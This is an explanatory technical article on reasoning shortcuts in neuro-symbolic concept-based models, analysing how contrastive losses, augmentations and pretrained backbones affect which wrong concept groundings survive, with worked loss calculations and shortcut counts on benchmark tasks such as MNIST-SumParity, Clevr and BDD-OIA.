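# Contrastive self-supervision and pretrained vision backbones against reasoning shortcuts in neuro-symbolic models

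## How concepts are learned from labels and rules, and how they go wrong

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from data, with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules. In one widely studied design, the neuro-symbolic predictor, a neural network recognises concepts in an image and a logical layer derives a label from them. A concept is a discrete, nameable property of the image, such as "digit 3" or "red light". Engineers write the rules that connect concepts to labels before training, and researchers call these rules the prior knowledge. The design is appealing because its labels comply with the rules and a person can trace each label back to concepts with familiar names.

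Developers usually train neuro-symbolic models on only images and final labels, because annotating every concept in every image is expensive. As a result, the network often learns concepts that produce the right labels but do not mean what their names suggest, a failure known as a reasoning shortcut. Annotating the concepts is the most direct remedy, but two cheaper ones need no concept labels. A contrastive loss is an extra training term that compares randomly altered copies of each image. A pretrained backbone is a large vision model that turns the image into features before the network predicts any concepts. How much either can help depends on what kind of wrong concept the network has learned and what allowed the network to learn it.

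### From image to label

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a survey by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), illustrates the steps with a driving example. Given a dashcam image, the network outputs a probability of 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light. The rule is that the car must stop if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian. To find the probability of "stop", the logical layer adds up the probabilities of all concept combinations for which the rule yields "stop". If the network treats the concepts as independent, a red light without a pedestrian has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, a pedestrian without a red light 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and both together 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The sum is 0.92. The green light doesn't affect this result because it isn't part of the rule.

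In general form the calculation is

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) · p(c | x), with the sum running over all concept assignments c.

Here x is the image, y is the label, and c is an assignment of a value to every concept. The network supplies p(c | x), and the rules supply p(y | c), which is 1 if they derive y from c and 0 otherwise. DeepProbLog is probably the best-known system that works this way. Since the number of assignments grows exponentially with the number of concepts, it first compiles the rules into a compact circuit that makes the sum practical to compute.

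Training minimises the label loss, −log p(y | x), averaged over the training examples. Gradient descent can do this because the whole formula is differentiable. The loss does not include the true concepts. It depends only on the total probability of the assignments that lead to the right label, however the network divides that probability among them.

Other systems handle uncertain concepts differently. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth, and the Semantic Loss penalises a network for outputs that violate the rules. These choices affect training, but all of these systems give the same label once the network is certain of its concepts. Marconato and colleagues explain that switching between them therefore does not remove the shortcuts in which every concept prediction is certain.

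### Why the label loss cannot pick out the right concepts

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) uses a small task, MNIST-SumParity, as its running example. The input is a pair of images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the label states whether the sum of the two digits is odd or even. The concepts are the two digit values.

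Suppose the images show a 3 and an 8. A network with the intended concepts outputs 3 and 8, the logical layer computes 11, and the label "odd" gets probability 1, so the loss is zero. A network that has learned only to tell odd digits from even ones might output 1 for every odd digit and 0 for every even digit. Its outputs here are 1 and 0, which sum to 1, so the label is again "odd" and the loss is again zero. The two networks give the same label for all hundred digit pairs, because the parity of a sum depends only on the parities of its terms. More training images would therefore not help.

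Another alternative is a network that outputs the next digit up each time (4 for a 3, 9 for an 8, and 0 for a 9). This flips the parity of both digits, so the parity of their sum stays the same. Millions of maps preserve the sum's parity.

Reasoning shortcuts can be described exactly by the grounding, a map from true concepts to predicted concepts that the literature writes as α. For each true concept, α gives the average of the network's predictions over all images that show it. The intended grounding is the identity, which sends 3 to 3 and 8 to 8. The odd-even network's grounding sends 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 to 0, and the other five digits to 1.

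A reasoning shortcut is then a grounding α that differs from the identity but gives the right label throughout the training data. Formally, β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination of true concepts g that occurs in training, where β stands for the rules. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) had defined a shortcut in terms of the loss, as a concept distribution that reaches the best possible likelihood on the training set without matching the true one. This definition separates shortcuts from ordinary mistakes. Better training can correct a network that misreads a sloppy 7, because the mistake usually lowers label accuracy, but it cannot correct a shortcut, which is already an optimum.

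### Collapse, permutation and mixed concepts

Some wrong groundings do more damage than others. The odd-even network shows a collapse, in which the model predicts the same concept for several true concepts. In the driving example, a collapse occurs when the model predicts "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians. The distinction can't then be recovered from the output. If a 3 and a 5 both come out as 1, for example, no table of corrections can turn each 1 back into the right digit.

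The next-digit network shows a permutation shortcut, meaning that it distinguishes all ten digits but gives them the wrong names. This is much easier to fix. Given some images with known digits, Hungarian matching, a standard assignment procedure, matches each predicted name to its true digit, and renaming the outputs repairs the model.

Mixed concepts are harder to spot. Imagine a network that outputs 3 for upright 3s and 5s, and 5 for slanted 3s and 5s. Both digits are odd, so every parity label stays correct. But each output covers some of both digits, so swapping the output names doesn't fix the error. Mixing can also occur across positions. Suppose the label indicates whether two bits differ (the "exclusive or", or XOR). A network that processes both bits together can output (0, 0) when they agree and (0, 1) when they differ. Its second output then represents a relation between the bits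 rather than either bit. According to Bortolotti and colleagues, matching recovers the true concepts exactly if each learned concept corresponds to one true concept up to a reversible renaming, and otherwise recovery can be arbitrarily difficult.

### Why it matters if the labels are right

Marconato and colleagues say in the survey that reasoning shortcuts are not a problem for someone who only wants accurate labels that follow the rules on familiar data. They become a problem when the concepts are used for anything else.

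A confused concept can cause errors when it is reused under new rules. If a network's "red light" concept also fires for pedestrians, the
original rule hides the mistake because both mean "stop". But if the same network is installed in an autonomous ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the vehicle may drive on with people in the road. Further training can also spread the error. If engineers later add a "stop sign" concept with its own stopping rule, the network may merge it with the corrupted "red light" concept.

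The harm to explanations is more obvious. If the car stopped for a pedestrian, the model's explanation would be a red light that is not there.

Formal verification is perhaps the most worrying case, because people use it when they want certainty. A verification tool can check a statement such as "the vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian", but "pedestrian" here means whatever the learned concept responds to. If the grounding is wrong, the tool can prove the statement without establishing anything about actual pedestrians.

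### The test tasks

Most of the tasks researchers use to test remedies are in rsbench, a benchmark suite that Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. These tasks range from digit sums to street scenes.

MNIST-SumParity is the parity task described above. Its training set may omit the pairs in which an even digit comes before an odd one, which are then used to test generalisation. In MNIST-EvenOdd the label is the sum itself, from 0 to 18, but the 6,720 training examples cover only some digit pairs, all with two even or two odd digits. These gaps allow shortcuts even if the network processes each digit separately. A further 5,040 examples test the model outside the training distribution.

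Kand-Logic has 4,000 training examples, each consisting of three small images. Each image contains three figures, which are squares, triangles or circles in red, blue or yellow. The label is positive if all three images follow the same pattern, for example if each has exactly two figures of one colour, or if each has three different shapes. Because colour or shape alone can satisfy the rule, a network can mistake one for the other.

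Clevr consists of computer-rendered scenes with simple three-dimensional objects. In the rsbench variant, each object has one of ten shapes, ten colours, two materials and three sizes. By default, a scene is positive if at least two objects share both colour and shape. When some combinations never occur in training, the network may mistake blue cones for red pyramids and vice versa.

BDD-OIA has 16,082 training images from real dashcams, 21 binary concepts such as "green light" and "stop sign", and four labels for the actions forward, stop, left and right. SDD-OIA is its synthetic counterpart, with the same concepts and, by default, the same rules, but with 6,820 rendered training scenes. Rendering lets researchers decide which concepts appear together. It also let Bortolotti and colleagues stage the ambulance scenario with changed rules, which real dashcam footage does not offer.

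### Measuring concept quality

The experiments repeatedly report label F1 and concept F1. An F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predictions of a value that are correct) and recall (the share of its true occurrences that the model finds). For the digit and shape tasks, rsbench computes F1 for each value and averages the scores with equal weights. For the driving tasks, it computes one score per action or per concept and averages those. High label F1 with low concept F1 is the typical sign of a shortcut. All concept measures need images with known concepts, but only for evaluation.

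Concept F1 has a blind spot of its own. The next-digit network gets a concept F1 of zero although it separates all ten digits perfectly. The collapse score looks at a different property, namely how many concept values the model uses at all:

collapse = 1 − p/m.

Here m is the number of possible values and p is the number that the model predicts at least once on the test set. The odd-even network uses two of the ten digits, so its collapse is 0.8. The next-digit network uses all ten, so its collapse is zero. Twenty-one binary concepts have about two million combinations, most of which never appear, so in that case m counts only the combinations that occur in the test set or among the predictions.

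A low collapse score can be misleading. A network that outputs digits at random uses all ten values, so it scores zero. The formula counts a value as used however rare it is, so the odd-even network also scores zero if errors on a few images make each of its eight unused digits appear once. Bortolotti and colleagues warn that low collapse can mean only that a model activates all concepts densely. The score can also be zero when concepts are mixed. It is meaningful only alongside concept F1, and preferably the full confusion matrix, the table of true against predicted concepts.

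### What decides whether a task has shortcuts

Some tasks admit many shortcuts and others none, and we can work out which before training. In their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues derived a count of the shortcuts among groundings that map each combination of true concepts to exactly one predicted combination. The count is the number of learnable groundings α for which β(α(g)) = β(g) holds on all combinations g in the training data, minus one for the identity. For probabilistic systems such as DeepProbLog, Marconato and colleagues note in the survey that a count of zero rules out all other shortcuts too, provided that the image determines the concepts and the concepts determine the label. The count depends on the knowledge, the training data, the loss and the set of learnable maps.

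Shortcuts can arise only when the knowledge maps several concept combinations to the same label. With two binary concepts, the rule y = 2c₁ + c₂ gives each combination its own label, which rules out shortcuts as long as the training data covers all four labels. The more permissive rule "c₁ or c₂" gives three of the four combinations the same label. Parity is an extreme case of a permissive rule.

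Training data can make up for part of this. Suppose a model learns to add digits from two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It can satisfy both by reading 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules out every reading but the correct one, because the first determines the value of 5 and the other values follow from it. MNIST-EvenOdd has shortcuts because its training set lacks such examples. In MNIST-SumParity, no additional pairs would help.

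Which groundings are optimal depends on the loss. With the two original sums, a network could also read both 2 and 5 as 4, provided it reads 3 as 1 and 4 as 5. Both sums would still be correct, so this grounding is optimal under the label loss. It is no longer optimal if the loss also rewards reconstructing the image from the predicted concepts, because the value 4 would have to decode into two different digits. A contrastive loss also changes which groundings are optimal, but it does not require reconstructing the image.

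The last factor is the set of maps the network can learn, which depends on its architecture. In the XOR task with all four bit pairs in the training data, a network that processes both bits together has 15 shortcuts. Each of the two pairs with equal bits can map to either equal pair, and the same holds for the two unequal pairs, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 groundings including the identity. If the same small network processes each bit separately, the only shortcut is to swap 0 and 1. A pretrained backbone mainly affects this set of learnable maps. If its weights stay fixed and only a small layer on top learns the concepts, that layer can learn only groundings it can compute from the backbone's features.

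## What a contrastive loss adds, and which wrong groundings it removes

A contrastive loss adds a second condition that a good grounding has to meet, without changing the rules, the training images or the network. Unlike the label loss, it compares the concept predictions or the features behind them. It is low when two altered copies of one image get similar outputs and copies of different images get different outputs. A network that outputs 1 for every odd digit has a high loss, because it gives a 3 and a 7 the same output. But a network that reads every digit as the next one up has the same loss as the intended network.

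### One training step

The usual contrastive loss is InfoNCE. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which uses this loss to learn image features without labels. Work on reasoning shortcuts has largely adopted this method.

A training step starts with a batch of N images. The program makes two copies of each image and randomly alters each copy, for example by cropping it, shifting its colours or blurring it. The network produces a vector for each of the 2N copies. Each copy's partner is the other copy of the same image, and the remaining 2(N − 1) copies are its negatives, the examples it should differ from. A batch of 128 images therefore gives each copy 254 negatives, and the largest batch in the SimCLR experiments, 8,192 images, gives 16,382.

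Next comes a similarity for every pair of copies. SimCLR uses the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

s(i, k) = (zᵢ · zₖ) / (‖zᵢ‖ ‖zₖ‖).

For a copy i with partner j, the loss is

ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ], with the sum running over all copies k except i itself.

The fraction has the form of a classifier's probability of picking copy i's partner from among all the other copies, where more similar copies are more likely to be picked. The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect that probability. The most similar copies dominate the sum when τ is low, and all copies count almost equally when it is high. The step averages ℓ over all 2N copies, using each one as i once.

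In a neuro-symbolic model, z can be the predicted concept distribution, which for a digit is a list of ten probabilities. If one copy of a 3 gets probability 0.9 for "3" and 0.1 for "5", and the other copy gets 0.8 and 0.2, their similarity is 0.99. A copy of an 8 with 0.9 for "8" and 0.1 for "3" has a similarity of 0.11 to the first copy. Since probabilities are never negative, the similarity can't fall below zero, and it reaches zero only when two predictions have no digit in common. At most ten predictions can be completely dissimilar to one another, so the network can't give every image an output completely dissimilar to the rest and has to sort the images into groups.

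The last part of the step combines the two losses,

L = L_label + w · L_contrastive,

and gradient descent changes the weights to lower the sum. Bortolotti and colleagues used this form in their 2025 experiments, with InfoNCE on the concept distribution. They tried values of w from 0.1 to 10 and settled on 0.1 for both MNIST-SumParity and Clevr.

### Concept predictions or features, together or in sequence

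SimCLR applies the contrastive loss to the output of a projection head, a small extra network that turns the image features into a shorter vector. After training, the user discards the projection head and keeps the features. Chen and colleagues found that this gives considerably better features than applying the loss to them directly.

For reasoning shortcuts, it matters a great deal where the contrastive loss is applied. Suppose it acts on the features and separates the ten digits into ten perfect clusters. The concept head, which comes after the features, can still map the five odd clusters to 1 and the five even ones to 0, so the concepts do not distinguish all the digits even though the features do. A contrastive loss directly penalises such a collapse only if it acts on the concept distribution. Applied to the features, it can at best make the right grounding easier to compute.

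A contrastive loss pushes different images apart. When it is applied to features, a vector with 128 entries can keep thousands of images distinct while two different 3s stay close together. Ten concept probabilities leave much less room, so the loss can push two 3s toward different concepts.

Developers can also choose when to apply the contrastive loss. In joint training, both losses act at every step, so merging two digits is penalised throughout training. In pretraining, developers first train the features with the contrastive loss alone, then train the model on labels with no penalty for mergers. If the features stay fixed in this second stage, the concept head can still merge the clusters. If they are trained further, the features may lose the distinction as well. Sansone and Manhaeve (2023), in *Learning Symbolic Representations Through Joint GEnerative and DIscriminative Training*,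 argue for joint training partly because it avoids the expense of a separate pretraining run.

### What the loss is worth in numbers

A small calculation shows what the loss can and cannot detect. Suppose a network is certain of every prediction, so each output is one-hot (probability 1 for one digit and 0 for the other nine). Two outputs then have similarity 1 if they are the same and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the temperature is 0.5 and each copy has 100 negatives, ten of each true digit. A negative with the same output as the copy adds exp(1/0.5) = e² ≈ 7.39 to the sum in the denominator, and one with a different output adds exp(0) = 1.

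If the network recognises all ten digits correctly, a copy of a 3 meets ten negatives with the same output and 90 with different ones. Its partner adds another 7.39. The loss is

−log [ 7.39 / (7.39 + 10 × 7.39 + 90) ] ≈ 3.14.

If the network only tells odd digits from even ones, 50 negatives share the output, and the loss rises to 4.06. The same calculation covers other groundings:

| Grounding | Negatives with the same output | Contrastive loss |
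|---|---|---|
| Every digit read correctly | 10 | 3.14 |
| Every digit read as the next one up | 10 | 3.14 |
| 3 and 5 merged, all others separate | 20 for a 3 or a 5, otherwise 10 | 3.21 |
| Only odd and even kept apart | 50 | 4.06 |
| One output for all digits | 100 | 4.62 |

The first two rows are equal because a renaming changes which of the ten positions holds the 1 in the same way for every image, so it doesn't affect which outputs agree. This also holds for uncertain predictions, because reordering two vectors in the same way changes neither their lengths nor the angle between them. The loss therefore doesn't depend on the names, whatever the temperature, batch size or weight.

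The first four groundings all have a label loss of zero on MNIST-SumParity, so only the contrastive term separates them. Even a small weight on that term makes the one-to-one groundings the best solutions, but training may move towards them only weakly. With w = 0.1, going from parity to ten separate digits lowers the total loss by 0.09, while undoing the last merger, between 3 and 5, lowers it by only about 0.006. Training may well sometimes stop with a few digits still merged.

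The temperature τ changes the size of these gaps but not the order of the groundings. The gap between correct digits and total collapse falls from 2.22 at τ = 0.1 to 1.47 at τ = 0.5 and 0.83 at τ = 1.

### Other images of the same concept

A perfect network in this example still has a loss of 3.14. A small part of that comes from false negatives, which are negatives that show the same concept as the image they are compared with. If all 100 negatives showed other digits, the loss would still be 2.68. InfoNCE cannot recognise false negatives because it uses no labels. Sansone and Manhaeve (2024), in *Unifying Self-Supervised Clustering and Energy-Based Models*, prove that minimising InfoNCE amounts to training a classifier in which every training image is its own class, so two different 3s belong to different classes.

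False negatives also have an effect out of proportion to their number. Each negative contributes to the gradient in proportion to its share of the denominator, and similar copies have the largest shares. Once the network reads all digits correctly, the ten false negatives make up 43% of the denominator, although they are only a tenth of the negatives. Training can then reduce the loss by widening any small difference between two 3s that survives the augmentations.

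The label loss usually penalizes such a split. If the task is to add two digits, reading some 3s as 5s produces wrong sums. But in the parity task all odd outputs are equally good, so the label loss doesn't penalize splitting an odd digit among them. For example, the network from the previous section outputs 3 for upright 3s and 5s, and 5 for slanted ones. If half of the images of each digit are slanted, every output still covers a tenth of the images, and the contrastive loss is again 3.14. So the contrastive loss doesn't distinguish this mixed concept from the correct grounding unless an augmentation changes the slant.

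False negatives affect binary concepts most. Even if a binary concept is perfectly balanced, half of the negatives are false, and these make up 87% of the denominator. The best one-hot grounding has a loss of 4.06 and one that ignores the concept has 4.62, so the gap is 0.56, compared with 1.47 for ten digits.

The problem is worse for rare concepts. Suppose a stop sign appears in five of every 100 images and the loss compares only this concept. A network that detects stop signs perfectly has an average loss of 4.49, only 0.13 lower than a network that never reports one. If the network's "stop sign" output instead responds to an unrelated property present in half of the images, such as a bright sky, the loss falls to 4.06. The contrastive loss therefore favours the wrong concept, and only the label loss can counteract this.

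Comparing all 21 concepts of a driving scene at once reduces the number of false negatives, because two scenes rarely agree on all of them. However, a difference in any concept can then be enough to separate two scenes. If they already differ in their traffic signs and lanes, also distinguishing a pedestrian from a red light does little to reduce the loss.

### Objectives without negatives

Some related methods avoid false negatives by using no negatives. They still train the network to give similar outputs for two copies of one image. The network could do this by giving every image the same output, so each method needs some other way to prevent that.

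Clustering methods have the network assign each image to one of a fixed number of clusters, and train it to predict the assignment of one copy from the other. SwAV, a well-known example, computes the assignments so that the clusters are equally large, and lets no gradient flow through them. Sansone and Manhaeve replace this procedure with an explicit penalty. One term rewards matching and confident predictions on both copies, and another is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution over the clusters and the network's average prediction. This cross-entropy grows without limit if a cluster stays empty. Leaving a digit unused therefore raises the loss much more than it does under InfoNCE, where going from ten digits to two raises it by 0.91.

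Self-distillation trains one version of a network, the student, to reproduce the output that another version, the teacher, gives for another copy of the same image. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. Because only the student receives gradients, the two do not simply settle on a constant output, although most methods add further safeguards.

These differences matter less for reasoning shortcuts than one might expect. Assuming equal cluster sizes suits ten balanced digit classes but is wrong for a rare class such as stop signs, and InfoNCE has much the same problem. None of these clustering objectives specifies which concept each cluster represents, so swapping clusters 3 and 8 leaves the objective unchanged.

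### How many parity shortcuts remain

For MNIST-SumParity, we can count exactly how many wrong groundings a successful contrastive loss removes. Assume that training includes all 100 digit pairs, that the same network processes both images, and that it gives all images of a digit the same output. A grounding is then a map from ten digits to ten digits.

Such a map fits the labels if the sum of any two outputs has the same parity as the sum of the two true digits. This happens in two ways. Either every digit keeps its parity, or every digit changes it. If some digits kept their parity and others changed it, a pair with one digit of each sort would get the wrong label. In both permitted cases each digit can go to any of five outputs. That makes 5¹⁰ maps per case and

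2 × 5¹⁰ = 19,531,250

maps in all. One of them is the intended grounding.

Now require that no two digits share an output. If parity stays the same, the five even digits can be arranged among themselves in 5! = 120 ways, and so can the five odd digits. If parity changes, the even digits take the five odd names in some order and the odd digits take the even names, again with 120 × 120 possibilities. The total is

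2 × (5!)² = 28,800.

These are exactly the maps with the lowest contrastive loss in the example above, because merging any digits raises the loss for those digits. The contrastive loss thus excludes more than 99.8% of the groundings that fit the labels, but it leaves 28,799 shortcuts, including the next-digit network.

The reduction is useful because a simple renaming repairs any of the remaining groundings. But the count describes the best case. It excludes mixed concepts, which are not maps from digits to digits, and it holds only if training reaches the minimum of both losses. Marconato and colleagues point out in their survey that contrastive learning, unlike some other remedies, has no formal guarantee of reducing the number of shortcuts.

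### Why training does not find the right names by itself

Having many bad solutions need not be a problem if training tends to find the good one. Neural networks often generalise even when far more of the solutions that fit their training data are bad than good. In the parity task, however, a symmetry prevents training from tending towards the intended names.

The last layer of the concept head has ten sets of weights, one for each digit name. Before training, the program normally draws all ten from the same random distribution, so they are exchangeable, meaning that any reordering of them was equally likely. For any one of the 28,800 renamings, σ, we can compare two training runs that use the same images, batches, augmentations and initial weights, except that the second run starts with its ten sets of output weights rearranged according to σ.

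At the first step, the second network makes the same predictions as the first, except under different names. Both losses are the same for the two networks, because σ preserves the parity of every sum and the contrastive loss doesn't depend on the names. The gradients are therefore the same up to the rearrangement, and so are the updated weights, since the usual optimisers apply one formula to all output weights. The same reasoning applies at every later step. If the first run ends with the intended grounding, the second ends with the renaming σ.

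The two starting points were equally likely, so the two outcomes are too. This holds for every σ, so all 28,800 one-to-one groundings are equally likely. Their probabilities add up to at most 1, and to less if some runs end in a collapse or a mixed concept. The intended grounding therefore has a probability of at most 1 in 28,800, or about 0.0035%.

Equal numbers of the permitted renamings send the output 3 to each of the ten digits, so a network trained in this way has exactly a one in ten chance of reading a typical 3 as a 3, with or without the contrastive loss. The loss can lower the collapse score from 0.8 to zero, but the expected share of correctly named digits stays at 10%, the level of random guessing.

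More data, longer training or better augmentations do not change the argument, because none of them distinguishes one name from another. Doing the contrastive training first does not help either, because a new concept head with random weights is as symmetric as before, however good its input features are. Information about the names can break the symmetry, for example a few images with known digits.

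### Rules that settle the names

The symmetry comes from the parity rule, not from contrastive learning. In other rules the concept names are not interchangeable, and for some of these rules, keeping the concepts distinct is enough to remove the wrong groundings.

The clearest case is a task that Sansone and Manhaeve adapted from the DeepProbLog experiments. Each example has three digit images, and the only information is that the third digit is the sum of the first two. A network can satisfy this by reading every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. Suppose training covers all such sums, and let φ(n) be the network's output for digit n. Then 0 + 0 = 0 gives φ(0) = 0, 1 + 1 = 2 gives φ(2) = 2φ(1), and continuing in this way gives φ(9) = 9φ(1). No output can exceed 9, so φ(1) is either 0, which is the total collapse, or 1, which is the intended grounding. Any objective that prevents the collapse therefore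 leaves only the correct grounding. Sansone and Manhaeve got correctly named digits by adding a clustering objective, whereas clustering without the addition rule produced groups of digits with arbitrary names.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) give similar counts for a range of tasks in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*. They wrote each task's constraints as a logic program and had a solver list every concept mapping that satisfies them, up to a limit of 10,000. They then repeated the search, allowing only one-to-one mappings. The result of this second search can be read as the best possible outcome of a contrastive loss.

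| Task | Shortcuts among all mappings | Shortcuts among one-to-one mappings |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-XOR | 1 | 1 |
| Kandinsky patterns (reduced) | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| Clevr variant | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA (each) | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

MNIST-Half uses the digits 0 to 4 and four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums force the model to read 0 and 1 correctly, but the other two allow two shortcuts. One reads 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, and the other reads them as 4, 1 and 2. The first gives 2 and 4 the same label, and the second gives 1 and 3 the same label, so requiring a different label for each digit removes both.

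In MNIST-EvenOdd, one of the 35 shortcuts survives. It swaps 0 with 5, 1 with 6, and so on up to 4 with 9. Each training pair joins a digit below five to a digit of five or more, so one goes up by five, the other goes down by five, and the sum stays the same. For example, 0 + 6 becomes 5 + 1. The swap does not preserve addition in general, since 1 + 2 would become 6 + 7. While the network is still uncertain, it gives some probability to such pairs outside the training set, and the label loss can then differ between the two runs. The shortcut is still a perfect solution, but the symmetry argument no longer proves that training reaches it as often as the intended one.

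Swapping 0 and 1 in both inputs leaves XOR unchanged. If the same network processes each bit separately, a contrastive loss does not remove this swap, because the swap keeps 0 and 1 distinct. The probability of learning the intended grounding is then at most one half. If a network processes both bits together and the contrastive loss keeps all four bit combinations apart, three of the 15 shortcuts remain: exchanging the two positions, flipping both bits, and doing both.

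A developer who wants to know whether separation will suffice has to search all one-to-one mappings, because checking only swaps of two concepts can miss a wrong grounding. Takemura and colleagues give a counterexample with three concepts arranged in a circle, where the only constraint is that each output must be one step after the one before. Moving all three concepts one step round the circle satisfies this constraint, even though swapping any two breaks it. Their solver searched all the mappings in less than a second, even on the driving tasks.

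The lower rows of the table are less encouraging. In the driving tasks, the solver reached its limit even with the one-to-one requirement. Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight made-up examples for each task outside MNIST, so a full training set may well leave fewer shortcuts. But a rule such as "stop for a red light or a pedestrian" treats its two concepts alike, so no amount of separation can determine which is which. Reconstruction has the same limitation. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) showed in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* that perfect reconstruction forces different concept combinations to get different predictions, but still allows every rearrangement that preserves the labels.

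## How the choice of augmentations decides which concepts survive

A contrastive loss rewards a network for giving two altered copies of an image the same output, so it trains the network to ignore whatever the augmentations change. A developer who adds random colour shifts, for example, assumes that colour does not matter. If that is true, the network learns to recognise the same concepts under different lighting. But if colour is itself a concept, the loss pushes the network to stop distinguishing colours, and training on more images does not correct this.

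### Checking the standard augmentations

SimCLR combines random crops, enlarged back to the original size, with horizontal flips, colour distortion and blur. According to *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021), a crop keeps between 8% and 100% of the image by default, and each copy has a 50% chance of being flipped.

Colour distortion is there for a good reason. Different crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, and Chen and colleagues found that colour histograms alone can tell images apart. A network trained only on crops could match copies by their colours and learn little about the objects. Stronger colour distortion raised the accuracy of a simple classifier on the learned features from 59.6% to 63.2%, and adding blur raised it to 64.5%. These figures are for ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose labels mostly name the main object, so a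 network loses little there by ignoring colour. In tasks with rules, the standard augmentations often change the concepts themselves:

| Task | Crop and enlarge | Horizontal flip | Colour distortion | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Can cut off a stroke | Makes a 2 look rather like a 5 | Harmless | Harmless if mild |
| Kand-Logic | Can remove a figure | Harmless | Changes red, blue and yellow | Harmless if mild |
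| Clevr | Changes apparent size | Harmless | Changes object colours | Can hide the shine of metal |
| Street scenes | Can remove a pedestrian | Swaps left and right | Changes red and green lights | Can hide distant signs |

In street scenes, a horizontal flip turns a left turn signal into a right one. It also reverses the correct action, since "left" and "right" are two of the four action labels in BDD-OIA. Developers can leave flips out, or swap the left and right concept outputs of the mirrored copy before the loss compares them.

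Rotation isn't in the standard set, but it is a natural choice for handwriting. Marconato and colleagues suggest slight rotations or shifts for MNIST and warn that a larger rotation can turn one digit into another. For example, a half-turn makes a 6 into a 9. The label loss at least penalizes merging these two digits, since one is even and the other odd, and merging them gives wrong labels even in the parity task.

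In their 2025 experiments, Bortolotti and colleagues adapted the crops to each dataset but kept colour jitter and blur. On MNIST they cropped to 20 of 28 pixels per side, which keeps about half of the area. On Clevr they cropped to 125 of 128 pixels per side, which keeps 95% of the area and hardly affects object size. The colour jitter is harder to justify on Clevr, where colour is a concept with eight possible values. One of the three classes in their version requires a large blue sphere and a small yellow one.

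### A colour concept under two losses

When the rules depend on colour and the contrastive loss penalises it, the result depends on the weight w on the contrastive term. Suppose figures are red, blue or yellow equally often, and the contrastive loss compares only the colour outputs. As in the earlier calculation, the temperature is 0.5 and the predictions are certain. There are 99 negatives, 33 of each colour. The label loss uses the unaltered image, and the contrastive loss compares that image with a copy whose colour is completely random.

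A network that reads colours correctly now gives the two copies the same output in only a third of the pairs. Its contrastive loss is 3.76 in those cases and 5.74 in the others, which averages 5.08. The alternatives do better:

| What the "colour" output reports | Loss without colour shifts | Loss with random colours |
|---|---|---|
| The colour | 3.76 | 5.08 |
| The same answer for every figure | 4.61 | 4.61 |
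| The shape (three equally common shapes) | 3.76 | 3.76 |

Suppose the label is the colour of the figure. A network that ignores colour and assigns each of the three colours a probability of one third has a label loss of log 3, or about 1.10, instead of zero. At w = 0.1, ignoring colour reduces the weighted contrastive term by only 0.05, so using colour is clearly better. At w = 10, the top of the range that Bortolotti and colleagues searched, the reduction is 4.7, so ignoring colour is better. At some weights in between, the total loss is lowest when the network predicts the right colour with less certainty.

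The label loss can preserve colour only if the labels depend on it, and a reasoning shortcut removes that dependence. If a network mistakes shape for colour in Kand-Logic and still gets the labels right, its label loss is zero, the same as for the intended grounding. The contrastive term is 1.32 lower for the shortcut, so any positive weight on that term gives the shortcut the lower total loss. The same could happen on Clevr, where a network that calls every large sphere blue and every small sphere yellow would get most labels right. Colour jitter leaves size unchanged but may remove colour information.

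Milder colour shifts do less damage. In this example, reporting the colour still has a lower loss than giving a constant answer if the shift changes a figure's colour category in fewer than about 43% of pairs. But if any pair changes category, reporting the shape has a lower loss than reporting the colour.

### What a loss can recover when the augmentations are right

Suppose the augmentations do leave every concept unchanged. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, worked out what a network can then learn. They describe an image by two groups of variables: content c, which the augmentations never change, and style s, which they may change. A function f turns both into an image, x = f(c, s). An augmentation produces a second image, x̃ = f(c, s̃), with the same content and a new style. The theorem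 rests on three further assumptions:

- The function f is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so an image determines its content and style.
- The variables have a smooth probability density that is positive almost everywhere, so essentially every combination of content and style can occur.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing, and its new value can fall anywhere in some small region around the old one.

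Style may depend on content. In their test images, for instance, hares tend to match the colour of their surroundings.

The version closest to contrastive learning concerns a network g with as many outputs as there are content variables, each between 0 and 1. Training minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)).

The first term is the average squared distance between the outputs for the two images. H is the entropy, which is highest when the outputs spread evenly over the available range. InfoNCE approximates this objective when there are very many negatives.

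The theorem is that every smooth network at the minimum satisfies g(x) = h(c) for some invertible function h. The proof constructs a function of the content alone that gives both images the same output and spreads its outputs evenly. No network can do better on either term, so every other optimal network must also have both properties. Its output can't depend on style, because the two images would then sometimes get different outputs. It also can't give different contents the same output, because its outputs are spread evenly.

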